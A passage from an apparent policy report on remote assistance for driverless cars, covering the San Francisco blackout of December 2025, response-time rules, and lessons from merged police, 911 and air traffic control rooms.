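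Letting people at the scene move the vehicle would also help. Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and other responders. If that worked reliably, an officer beside the car could answer before a remote agent did. But the car would need a way to tell officers from people posing as them.

This approach is more useful to a regulator than setting a single number of seconds. The company would declare how each kind of robot waits and what delay that allows, and the city could check that delay against its own streets. The city should also publish the waiting behavior so that fire crews know what a silent car will do, just as controllers know what a silent aircraft will do.

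### An answer to an old picture

A prompt answer can still be wrong if the scene has changed since the camera recorded it. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these delays for the connection itself, which do not include the time an agent spends thinking:

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American centers | 150 | Not published |
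| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure, and no federal rule limits the delay. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 18 feet in 500 milliseconds.

The agent's thinking time usually adds far more delay than the connection does. In Cummings's example, a Waymo operator approved a left turn after the light had turned red. Suppose a yellow light lasts four seconds, the agent takes three seconds to look and reply, and the picture shows the light at a random moment of its yellow phase. From an American center, the picture and the reply together spend 0.3 seconds in transit, so the answer reaches the car while the light is still yellow only about one time in six. From a center abroad, it is one time in eight. Even with no transmission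 delay, it would be only one in four. It is better to ask a remote agent which light applies to the car's lane than what color a changing light is, because the answer will still be true ten seconds later.

In January 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco went through a red light after a wrong command from a remote operator, according to Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years. Waymo's report to federal regulators, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), may describe the same event. It says the car had been stopped at the junction, set off while facing a red light, and braked when it detected a moped crossing. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car. There was no contact and no reported injury. The report never mentions a remote operator, so if the event is the same, regulators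 who relied on the report would have blamed the software alone.

People who drive cars remotely also misjudge traffic lights. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) analyzed the occasions when an onboard safety driver had to intervene during remote driving. Lights turning red accounted for 7.65 percent of them. In 71.4 percent of those cases the remote driver had made the wrong decision, such as trying to get across or braking too hard, and in the other 28.6 percent the remote driver had reacted late, slowly or not at all. These percentages could come from as few as 14 red-light cases out of 183 interventions, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a faster connection would not prevent most of these errors.

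### "The car can say no"

The companies mainly reply that late or mistaken advice can't do much harm, because the vehicle checks the advice before moving. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the agent had seen stale video. Motional's software won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. Waymo pointed to a recording in which its car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

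This works well for advice about paths, since the car's sensors can detect a cyclist as it sets off. It works much less well when the car needs a person to interpret something. Koopman's examples include reading an unusual traffic signal, understanding a gesture from someone directing traffic, and deciding whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light. The software asks because it can't tell, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In the January 2024 event, the car braked for the moped, which it could detect for itself, but it had already accepted the wrong answer about the light, the same kind of failure as with the school bus in Austin.

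Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever the software accepts bad advice, and would have the software hand over completely to a qualified human driver when it can't handle a situation. The first proposal is sound, because it gives companies a reason to design questions well and keep checking the answers. The second would make things worse in cases like the yellow light, because a remote driver sees the same outdated picture and would also have to steer by it.

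A simpler safeguard is to put a time limit on each answer. May Mobility says its system already blocks expired commands, but its letter lists this among its security measures and gives no expiry time. The limit should depend on the question. An answer about a parked truck could stay valid for a minute, while permission to enter a junction should lapse within a second or so unless the car's own sensors still support it.

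Rejecting advice also has a drawback, because the car stays where it is. Smith raised the possibility of cars rejecting everything their remote assistants suggest and remaining stuck. A car at the curb can reject a doubtful answer and request another, but one stopped across a tram line can't do that for long. Companies should therefore report how often their cars reject advice, where each car was waiting, and how long it stayed there afterward.

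## The night every robotaxi asked at once: San Francisco, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but a car may first request confirmation from a remote agent that it can go. Hundreds of cars needed this confirmation within a few hours, and many of them stood still in traffic while they waited.

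Waymo published its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, three days later. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but requests for confirmation spiked and the agents fell behind. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. The number of checks grows with the size of the fleet and the number of dark signals each car meets, so a practice that suited a small fleet could overwhelm the agents serving a large one.

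### 829 cars, 1,593 stops

At a hearing on January 9, Waymo's representative refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed the number in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger service. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition, which covers cars that can't proceed without outside help.

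KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and the cars averaged nearly two stops each. The stops totaled at least 53 hours, and possibly much longer, since Waymo hasn't said how long they lasted.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help.

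The city's transportation agency replied on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. Combining Waymo's filing with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | First signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks the way |
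| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers start calling its first-responder line |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters leave for a fire near Grant Avenue; the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
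| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 p.m. | That dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder line and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers on hold could not help 911 callers, on a day when the 911 center took about 40 percent more calls than usual (3,978 against an average of 2,785) and the fire department's calls for service rose by 58 percent.

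The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them blocked buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks these counts are far too low, because its staff were too busy to write everything down.

### What officials still disputed

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told supervisors that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both could be right. The car at the substation was blocking a fire engine at 2:20 p.m., but one such case doesn't prove that the agents were already behind.

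Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency crews moved its cars by hand, while the city recorded at least four in which crews moved a driverless car. Waymo staff and tow trucks retrieved another 62 cars.

The cause is harder to check. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't get an answer however many agents are free. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections.

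Philip Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post that Smart Cities Dive quoted, and the record supports him, although Waymo called the evening a novel challenge. The December outage was much larger, but the same phone line had already failed on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the June problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

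At a hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, took full responsibility for "the communication gaps that occurred that evening". He would not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges, and the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for day-to-day work but not for a disaster.

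### How a backlog grows

Suppose six agents can each handle 20 requests an hour, or 120 in total. On a normal evening, 90 requests arrive each hour, which keeps the agents busy three-quarters of the time. Then a power outage doubles requests to 180 an hour.

After an hour, the agents have answered 120 cars and 60 are still waiting. At 120 cars an hour, the last car in line waits 30 minutes. If nothing changes, 120 cars are waiting after the second hour, and the last one waits an hour. The queue grows by one car a minute for as long as the shortfall lasts, even though each agent is working as fast as before.

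The backlog also lasts longer than the surge that caused it. If requests fall back to 90 an hour after the first hour, the agents can handle only 30 extra requests an hour, so clearing the backlog of 60 takes another two hours, and the delays last three hours in total. Something similar may explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., although Waymo had suspended rides at 5:55. The cars still on the street also had to cross dark intersections to get home, and each crossing could produce a new request.

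The public figures don't show how far short Waymo's agents fell. The 7,000 dark-signal crossings over 11 hours average about 636 an hour. If the cars had asked about every one and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the load would have been about 5 erlangs, compared with the 70 agents Waymo reported having on duty worldwide two months later. But if half the crossings fell in a single hour and each request took two minutes, the load would have been 117 erlangs. The requests must have been very bunched or slow to answer, or only some of the agents could take them. Waymo could settle this by publishing the number of requests and the handling time for each quarter-hour of the evening.

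### How the older systems shed load

The Erlang C formula assumes that calls arrive independently, so neither a 911 center nor a robot company can use it to plan for an evening like this. Emergency centers have other methods for handling surges.

Emergency dispatch centers group duplicate calls. When 15 people report the same building explosion, the call-taker only has to confirm that each caller after the first means the same building and has nothing to add. If that takes 30 seconds instead of three minutes, the 14 extra calls take 7 minutes of work instead of 42.

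They also call in off-duty staff. In Los Angeles, the share of calls answered in time was 19 percentage points higher on a day with ten more operators. But these staff need time to arrive, so calling them in works best for surges that managers can predict.

Many centers can also send calls they can't take to a neighboring center, as Utah's rules allow by agreement. A failure in April 2014 showed why switching quickly matters. A software fault at a routing hub in Colorado kept 911 calls from reaching 81 centers in seven states for up to six hours, and more than 6,600 calls failed, according to the Federal Communications Commission. Service recovered when the contractor moved the traffic to its other hub, in Miami. Spare capacity for an overloaded center, like the backup for this broken network, can't help until somebody notices the problem.

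Air traffic managers can reduce controllers' workload by keeping aircraft on the ground. In November 2025, when many controllers were absent during a government shutdown, the FAA made airlines cut flights at 40 major airports, first by 4 percent and then by 6 percent.

The most drastic case came on September 11, 2001. The FAA's command center stopped departures nationwide at about 9:25 a.m. At about 9:42 it ordered aircraft already flying to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 landed safely. The FAA was responding to hijackings, not workload, but the sequence matters for robotaxis because stopping departures did not affect aircraft already in the air. Those needed a separate instruction, which diverted them instead of letting them continue to their destinations.

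### Which of these a robot company can copy

The six-agent example gives a rough comparison. In every row, requests arrive at 180 an hour from the start of the surge until the remedy takes effect.

| Remedy | Longest queue | Queue gone after |
|---|---|---|
| None; requests fall back to 90 an hour after one hour | 60 | 3 hours |
| Six more agents start after 45 minutes | 45 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| One answer covers many cars after 15 minutes, cutting requests to 60 an hour | 15 | 30 minutes |
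| Every car parks after 15 minutes and stops asking | 15 | 23 minutes |

Grouping requests is the most attractive remedy, and Waymo has adopted a version of it. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars the context to cross dark signals without asking for help. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

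One answer now moves hundreds of cars, so a region marked wrongly, or left marked after the power returns, endangers people at every junction in it rather than at just one. Two people should agree before Waymo marks a region, and the mark should expire unless somebody renews it. A car should still ask an agent when it sees something the mark doesn't cover, such as a police officer directing traffic.

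Rerouting offers less because Waymo's agents already form one pool across several centers, so there is no separate, idle center to take the overflow. Jain said that the agents' location had made no difference that night. But even a single pool can't easily absorb a surge from 829 cars, more than a quarter of the 3,000 that Waymo reported in February. Rerouting suits the first-responder line better. A dispatcher who wants a car moved could speak to any trained employee who can see the car's position, and the company could keep that line separate from the queue of requests from cars.

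The table shows that extra staff arrive too late to be the main defense. Waymo told supervisors it had improved its staffing for major incidents. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quoted Cooper as saying a line of communication is now always open for large events.

Parking the cars is the fastest response, as long as they stop where they do no harm. If all 829 had been out at once, they would have needed about three miles of curb, at 20 feet each. Waymo had begun returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because some of its facilities had lost power. But it sped up the parking and recalls only when it suspended service, almost an hour after the backlog began. A depot that has to take in the fleet during a blackout needs a generator.

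The company could also act before the requests arrive. Waymo detected dark signals at noon, five hours before its agents fell behind. It has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, which is useful but triggers only after cars start sending them. Suppose 400 cars are in the blackout area, each meets three dark signals an hour, and a car requests confirmation at 15 percent of them. That makes 180 requests an hour. Six agents kept busy no more than 80 percent of the time can handle 96, enough for 213 cars. The company should park the other 187 as soon as it knows the size of the blackout, starting with those that have no passengers. This would deny rides to people who may need them, but on December 20 the city was already telling residents to stay home.

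The calculation requires the rate of requests per dark signal, which Waymo could measure from its December 20 records. A delivery company could do the same for a snowfall, using requests per blocked sidewalk.

### Thirty seconds for firefighters

Missy Cummings argued within days that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operators, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California was already writing rules. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, required robotaxi companies to have an emergency phone line, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted detailed regulations on April 28, 2026.

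Since July 1, a company has had to staff that line so that somebody who knows the car's situation answers within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency crews beside a car must be able to reach remote staff by voice just as quickly. The summary mentions no allowance for late answers, whereas the 911 standard is met when 90 percent of calls are answered on time.

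The phone rule looks achievable. The city's 31 calls came over about five hours, or roughly six an hour. If each took five minutes of work, three people reserved for the line would answer nearly 99 percent within 30 seconds by the Erlang C formula. The company would need somewhat more people because calls bunch together in an emergency and other cities would also use the line. By this arithmetic, the only explanation for a 53-minute wait is that too few people were answering the line.

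Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. A company then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On December 20 the first message about the Grant Avenue fire went out at 5:32 p.m., so under the new rule Waymo would have had to redirect its cars by 5:34. The March hearing had left this open because Cooper wouldn't commit to connecting the city's messages to Waymo's software. An order to leave won't help a car that is still waiting for permission to cross a junction, so the order has to override the confirmation check as long as the car's own sensors show a clear path.

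The rules do little to address the December backlog. The 30-second limit applies to answering emergency officials, and the committee's summary includes no time limit for answering the cars. It also includes no maximum number of vehicles per remote assistant, though assistants need training and a driver's license, which can be foreign.

The new reports have a similar gap. Companies must report each "immobilization", which the rules define as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when somebody retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely. More than 96 percent of the December stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most about 64 of the 1,593 would have counted. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes, then got its answer and drove on, would not appear. The utilities commission's wider measure covers such stops, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for its regular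 reports. The city has asked the commission to reject that claim, and it wants companies to write emergency plans that scale with their fleets and rehearse them with local agencies. Waymo says the outage raised no issue that the commission's proceeding needs to address.

### Texas and the freeway ban

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, requires an authorization for commercial driverless vehicles. The state has enforced it since May 28, 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The public can file safety complaints against a company. Each vehicle must carry a recording device and be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026).

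EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the tighter rules to robotaxis that had blocked emergency crews. Companies must also give the state a plan that tells crews how to deal with their vehicles. The proposed rules presented by a police official included a public phone number and a QR code on each vehicle leading to the plan, according to a Citizen Portal meeting summary. The summary mentions no deadline for answering the phone. A firefighter can scan the code to learn how to put a car in park, but this will help much less when a street is full of robotaxis.

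The California DMV used its new enforcement powers to bar Waymo from the state's freeways, effective November 11, 2026. The DMV said it acted because Waymo cars kept driving into active construction zones, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). On November 5, three cars had entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

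The DMV's stated grounds for the ban don't include remote response. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that to return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Neither account covers whether any of the cars had first asked an agent for help. The DMV should find out, and NHTSA should do the same in the school bus cases.

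The DMV can now cut the number of cars a company runs in a given area, where previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. If Waymo can't show that its agents would keep up with requests during another citywide outage, the DMV could limit the fleet to the number of cars they can handle, and raise the limit when the company proves that its cars ask for help less often or park sooner.

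## Merging centers and losing local knowledge

San Francisco's stalled robotaxis were waiting for help from agents in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. Police forces, 911 centers and the FAA have also moved control rooms away from the places they serve, usually to merge small ones or to find staff. Robot companies have had remote staff from the start, so they can learn from these moves, but some of the problems blamed on distance had other causes.

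### The car beside the M9

Scotland replaced its eight regional police forces with one, Police Scotland, in 2013 and began merging their control rooms. It merged the rooms partly to save money, but also because the old forces' computer systems couldn't communicate with each other and sending officers across the old boundaries was cumbersome. Lord Beckett accepted this account when he sentenced the force over the events below (Judiciary of Scotland, *HMA v Police Service of Scotland*, 2021).

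Service centers took calls from the public, and area control rooms sent officers. A computer system called STORM linked the two.

At about 6:17 a.m. on July 5, 2015, a car carrying John Yuill and Lamara Bell left the M9 motorway and went down an embankment near Bannockburn. Yuill died at about the time of the crash. Bell was badly hurt and couldn't get out. At 11:28 a.m. a member of the public rang 101, the police non-emergency number, to report a stationary car at the foot of the embankment. He had seen nobody in it and assumed its owner had abandoned it. A police officer at the Bilston Glen service center, near Edinburgh, wrote the details down but didn't enter them in STORM, so the area control room didn't learn of the car.

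Another member of the public found the car at about 9:40 a.m. on July 8, some 70 hours after the call. Bell was still conscious, but she died in hospital four days later. If the call had been entered in STORM, officers would have reached the scene within a few hours. A fatal accident inquiry found that she would probably have survived without an "organisational failure" that let one person's error go undetected, according to BBC News' *M9 crash victim's suffering 'almost incomprehensible'*.

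Police Scotland pleaded guilty to a health and safety offense, and Lord Beckett fined it £100,000. His starting point was between £600,000 and £1.1 million, but he reduced the fine because taxpayers would pay it and a large one would leave less money for policing, an argument a robot company couldn't make.

### What the merger contributed

The forgotten entry explains why nobody went to the car that Sunday, but not why nobody noticed the omission on Monday or Tuesday. Before the crash, Police Scotland had no check that staff created a STORM record for every call that needed one, and it had never considered the risk that they might forget. Sheriff James Williamson, who led the inquiry, found that the force had no way of comparing officers' notebooks with the action taken, according to STV News' *M9 crash victim Lamara Bell endured 'almost incomprehensible' suffering*. Nor could the force learn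 from near misses, according to *HMA v the Office of the Chief Constable*, from Scotland's prosecution service (COPFS).

A small control room needs this check as much as a large one. If staff forget one entry in 100,000, a country whose police take two million calls a year will lose 20 of them, however many rooms share the work. Merging the rooms makes it cheaper to catch those 20, because one force can build a single check for everybody.

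The merger made a slip more likely. Lord Beckett noted that the error happened during considerable restructuring and that Bilston Glen had staffing difficulties. The inquiry found that the officer had too little training for the job. It also described staff shortages, three confusing call systems and a sergeant working overtime, according to Rayo's *Police Scotland 'Organisational Failure' says M9 crash inquiry report*. Those are faults in how Police Scotland carried out the merger, and it could have avoided them by hiring and training people first. Dividing the work between two buildings also left the STORM entry as the only link between the person who knew about the car and the people who could send somebody to it.

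Lost local knowledge had no visible part in it. The caller gave a good enough location, and the officer wrote it down.

The inspectorate of Scottish police, which reviewed call handling after the deaths, also found that understaffed control rooms in the north were diverting unanswered calls to central Scotland. Its interim report said this was "creating additional risk". Police Scotland postponed closing its rooms in Aberdeen and Inverness. Holyrood's *Inadequate oversight of new Police Scotland call handling model, warns review* reports that the inspectorate's final report made 30 recommendations and asked the police authority to approve no further mergers until it had independent assurance that the force was ready. DGWGO, a news site in southwest Scotland, reported that local knowledge and pressure on staff to end calls quickly were among the main worries of police staff, elected officials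 and the public, but these worries don't show how often operators sent cars to the wrong village.

By early 2017 the merged service was answering more than 97 percent of emergency calls within 10 seconds, according to the police's own figures for one week in The Edinburgh Reporter's *Police response to HMICS report on call handling* (2017). That is far better than in Atlanta or Los Angeles. But faster answering wouldn't have helped Bell, because the man who reported her car got through.

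The sheriff made no recommendations, since the force had already changed its procedures, according to DWF's *Reform of Fatal Accident Inquiries ruled out* (2024).

### Newark moves to Philadelphia

In the American case, the work moved to another city and much of the staff refused to move with it. Approach controllers guide aircraft by radar on their way into and out of an airport, and they don't need to be near it. Until July 2024, Newark's approach controllers worked at Westbury on Long Island, in the same facility as the controllers for Kennedy and LaGuardia. The FAA then moved responsibility for Newark to its Philadelphia facility.

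The FAA had been planning the move to Philadelphia since at least August 2020, when it wrote to the controllers' union about a "critical staffing shortfall", according to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication. Newark's area had 33 of its intended 63 certified controllers, or 52 percent, and the FAA considers 85 percent healthy. Long Island is expensive, and trainees there often failed. The FAA expected to recruit more easily in Philadelphia and to free space at Westbury for training other controllers. The Air Current found no historical data to support the claim that trainees would succeed more often after the move.

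*Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* (Brodsky, 2026) describes an inspector general's audit of the FAA's effort to move controllers to Philadelphia. Incentives of up to $100,000 drew seven volunteers, and the FAA sent forced reassignment notices to 17 other people. Twelve people moved, and six of them had retired or left by October 2025, 15 months after the move. By then, about a quarter of the 24 people who had volunteered or received a notice were still doing the job in Philadelphia.

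The FAA's published staffing counts fill in the rest. Subtracting the Newark area from the Philadelphia total gives the last row.

| Certified controllers | 2024 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newark area | 33 of 63 (52%) | 22 of 46 (48%) | 28 of 46 (61%) |
| Rest of the Philadelphia facility | | 60 of 68 (88%) | 46 of 68 (68%) |

The Newark area has recovered somewhat, but it still has fewer certified controllers than before the move. Its staffing percentage looks better mostly because the target is smaller. Its 28 controllers would be 44 percent of the old target of 63. The rest of the Philadelphia facility lost 14 controllers in under a year. The New York facility had 129 controllers in June 2026, or 57 percent of its target of 226, according to *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA doesn't expect it to reach 70 percent until after 2027.

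Under the original arrangement, 14 (two more than the audit counts as having moved) of the 22 controllers working Newark in August 2025 were due to return to New York by the end of July 2026. Only eight would have remained unless new controllers were certified. In October 2025 the FAA therefore offered the relocated controllers extra allowances and a priority transfer to any facility in the country if they stayed two more years. The Air Current saw this as a sign that the strategy was working more slowly than planned. The inspector general concluded that the FAA had no clear plan for staffing Philadelphia adequately. The project cost nearly $40 million in equipment and buildings, and the FAA expects to spend more than $30 million on staff.

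Moving controllers from an overstretched facility to a new one was bound to leave both short-staffed while trainees learned the job. The plan could still succeed by the end of the decade if the trainees qualify and stay.

### Ninety seconds without radar

The controllers moved to Philadelphia, but STARS, the system that processed their radar data, stayed in New York. According to the FAA (2025), telecommunications lines carried the data from there to Philadelphia. On April 28 and May 9, 2025, a fault cut radar and radio for about 90 seconds each time. At 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet, an aircraft covers a little over six nautical miles in that time, twice the separation that approach controllers normally keep.

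Within days, repeated equipment outages led to a staffing shortage, because some controllers took time off to recover from the stress and the FAA had nobody who could quickly replace them. The agency slowed traffic into Newark, where runway work was already causing delays.

The inspector general drew no clear link between the transfers and the two blackouts, which came from a faulty line, but he found that telecommunications outages at the Philadelphia facility had risen 28 percent since the move. The relocation was still partly responsible for the blackouts because the FAA chose a layout that relied on a long data feed, even if another line might have held up. According to Skores in *Thousands of flights were delayed at Newark Airport*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the previous administration for moving the controllers without hardening the data lines. However, the plan dates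 from the first Trump administration.

In July 2025 the FAA switched to new fiber on two separate paths and kept a temporary satellite link as a backup. It also planned a local radar hub in Philadelphia by the end of that summer, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Announces Completion of Another Major Milestone for Operations at Newark* (2025). It would have been more careful to build the hub and the second path before moving anyone.

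Long communication lines are a weakness elsewhere too. *Northeast Flight Delays* (Prussin and Soisson, 2026) reports that the FAA halted flights at Newark, Kennedy and Teterboro in September 2026 after an Amtrak crew accidentally cut a fiber line. Kennedy was affected even though its approach controllers had never left Long Island.

Newark is now limited to 36 arrivals and 36 departures an hour until October 30, 2027, a year later than the FAA had earlier proposed. Even under the limit, only 75 percent of the airport's flights were on time, according to Ryan.

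### What American 911 mergers gained

Merging 911 centers reduces the number of seats they need, as the Erlang C formula showed, and it helps most at night. Suppose two towns each have one call-taker on the night shift, busy a tenth of the time. One caller in ten finds that person already on the phone. If the same two people share a queue, only about one caller in 55 has to wait. In a shared room, somebody can also cover a break or take over the radio during a cardiac arrest. Small centers struggle to pay for a full-time trainer or new dispatch software, but a large one can spread the cost over many more calls.

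Merging can also remove the need to transfer calls. In Randolph County, Missouri, a center that had already taken over police calls began handling all fire calls in November 2025. Its director, Shelby Creed, told KBIA (2026) that response times had fallen because callers no longer had to wait for a transfer between departments. This is plausible, since transferred callers have to wait for a second person to pick up and often have to answer the same questions again.

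RapidSOS, which sells software to 911 centers, reports in *How Linda Zerwin Consolidated 22 Dispatch Centers into 2* that DuPage County, Illinois, saved $10 million by merging its centers. It says fire response times fell from 50 seconds to 15, which presumably covers only the time taken to send an engine. Better software and procedures may also account for some of the improvement.

A consultant's study for South Dakota's 911 board (911 Authority, 2025) found that centers with few calls and a high cost per call scored lower on efficiency. But a small, expensive center can still send an ambulance quickly.

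Consolidation went less well in Pennsylvania. A 2015 law ended state funding for the last two city-run centers, in Allentown and Bethlehem, from June 2019, and both had to merge with county centers. Government Technology's *Involuntary 911 Center Consolidation Comes with Growing Pains* reports that staff left, the counties had to bring in new equipment, and dispatch slowed. The evidence for the delay was thin. Firehouse's *PA County 9-1-1 Calls Taking Longer to Dispatch Since Merger* reports that the head of Allentown's firefighters' union had noticed a lag but hadn't yet checked the data.

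Rural Health Research Gateway, which tracks federally funded research, says closing and merging centers has become the main response to shortages of money and staff, with little data on how this affects ambulance response times. It lists a project to collect the first comprehensive data. Most of the evidence so far comes from directors describing their own mergers or from unions that opposed them. This evidence is stronger for cost savings than for faster response times.

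### What a local knows

A caller in a small town may say that there has been a crash by the old creamery, which closed in 1987. A call-taker who grew up there knows the spot, and may also know that the road under the railway bridge floods and the ambulance should come the other way. Most of this knowledge can go into a system, with some losses:

| What a local knows | What can replace it | Where the replacement fails |
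|---|---|---|
| Where "the old creamery" is | A gazetteer, a list of place names and their positions | Nicknames that nobody entered; two places with the same name |
| Where the caller probably is | Location data from the phone | The caller saw the crash and drove on |
| Which road floods after heavy rain | A map with warnings | Nobody has reported this morning's flood |
| How traffic normally moves through an area | Training and certification for that area | It can take years |

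Scotland's reforms included work on a single gazetteer for all its emergency services, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Report on Police Scotland's progress regarding call handling published today* (2018). A gazetteer keeps local knowledge available when the people who know the area are off shift or have retired, but people still have to correct it. A merged center therefore needs somebody in each district whose job includes sending in changes, and a quick way for crews to report map errors.

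Air traffic control doesn't treat general experience as a substitute for local knowledge. A controller with 20 years at another facility must train on the new airspace before working it alone, and that can take years, according to FLYING's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace*. The FAA certifies people one position at a time, so trainees can work some positions without an instructor before they finish training on the whole area. In May 2025 the Newark area had 21 controllers and supervisors in training. Ten were training on live traffic, and all ten were certified on at least one position, though only three of them were certified on more than one.

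The move also separated Newark's controllers from Kennedy's, who handle the adjacent airspace. Controllers in the same room can settle a conflict between two flights by talking to each other directly, an advantage that certification doesn't cover. Newsday reported that some critics of the move argued for keeping the two groups together.

### Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines

A robot sends its position with each request, so the first two rows of the table matter much less to its agents. They have to interpret vague place names only when a police officer or passer-by phones to report a stuck car. The flooded road matters as much to a robot car as to an ambulance, but a company can put a warning in the map that every car uses. After one car meets deep water, the others can avoid it, and the agent in Arizona doesn't need to remember it.

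The harder part is local traffic law and custom, where Waymo's staffing has drawn the most criticism. Its agents abroad, about half the total, must hold a local driver's license but don't need an American one. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with overseas agents. Motional has a few agents who can't get an American license because of a physical disability.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that anyone who influences how a car drives on American roads should pass the test that American drivers pass. Rules differ between countries, and a foreign test won't cover the American ones. The office's report adds that operations abroad may fall under foreign laws on cybersecurity and data protection. It also objects to the longer delay when agents work abroad, although an agent's thinking time adds far more delay than the distance does.

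Waymo replies that its agents only advise the car. The company reviews each agent's driving history and criminal record, tests agents for drugs when hiring and afterward, and checks their color vision and spatial recognition.

Waymo's argument is good for a question about which way to go around a parked van, since a careful driver from Manila can judge that as well as one from Phoenix. It is much weaker for a question that depends on the law. Agents are asked whether a school bus has its signals on because the answer determines whether the car must stop, and an agent who knows that rule well will probably look more carefully at the bus.

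The license Markey wants is a crude test of local knowledge, though. American states write their own traffic laws, and a driver licensed in Michigan has never had to learn those of Texas. Requiring American licenses wouldn't have helped with the school bus in Austin, since that agent was in Michigan. Background checks make a dishonest agent less likely, but they don't affect which country's courts can demand the video.

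On March 31, 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said the senator would soon introduce a bill to set standards for where agents work, how much delay their connection may have, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. The qualification and reporting standards would do the most good. Limiting where agents work would make it harder to send night requests to people working in daylight, which is one of the better reasons for a center abroad.

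### Certificates by city

The FAA's practice suggests that a short test for each city would be a better qualification for agents than a license from any particular government. The test would cover the rules and customs agents need to know to answer the cars' requests, such as school bus laws, tram lanes, turns on red and the hand signals of local police. Waymo's software already sends requests only to agents certified for the task, so it could also check that they are certified for the city. The test should take days, because agents answer narrow questions and don't manage a whole airspace.

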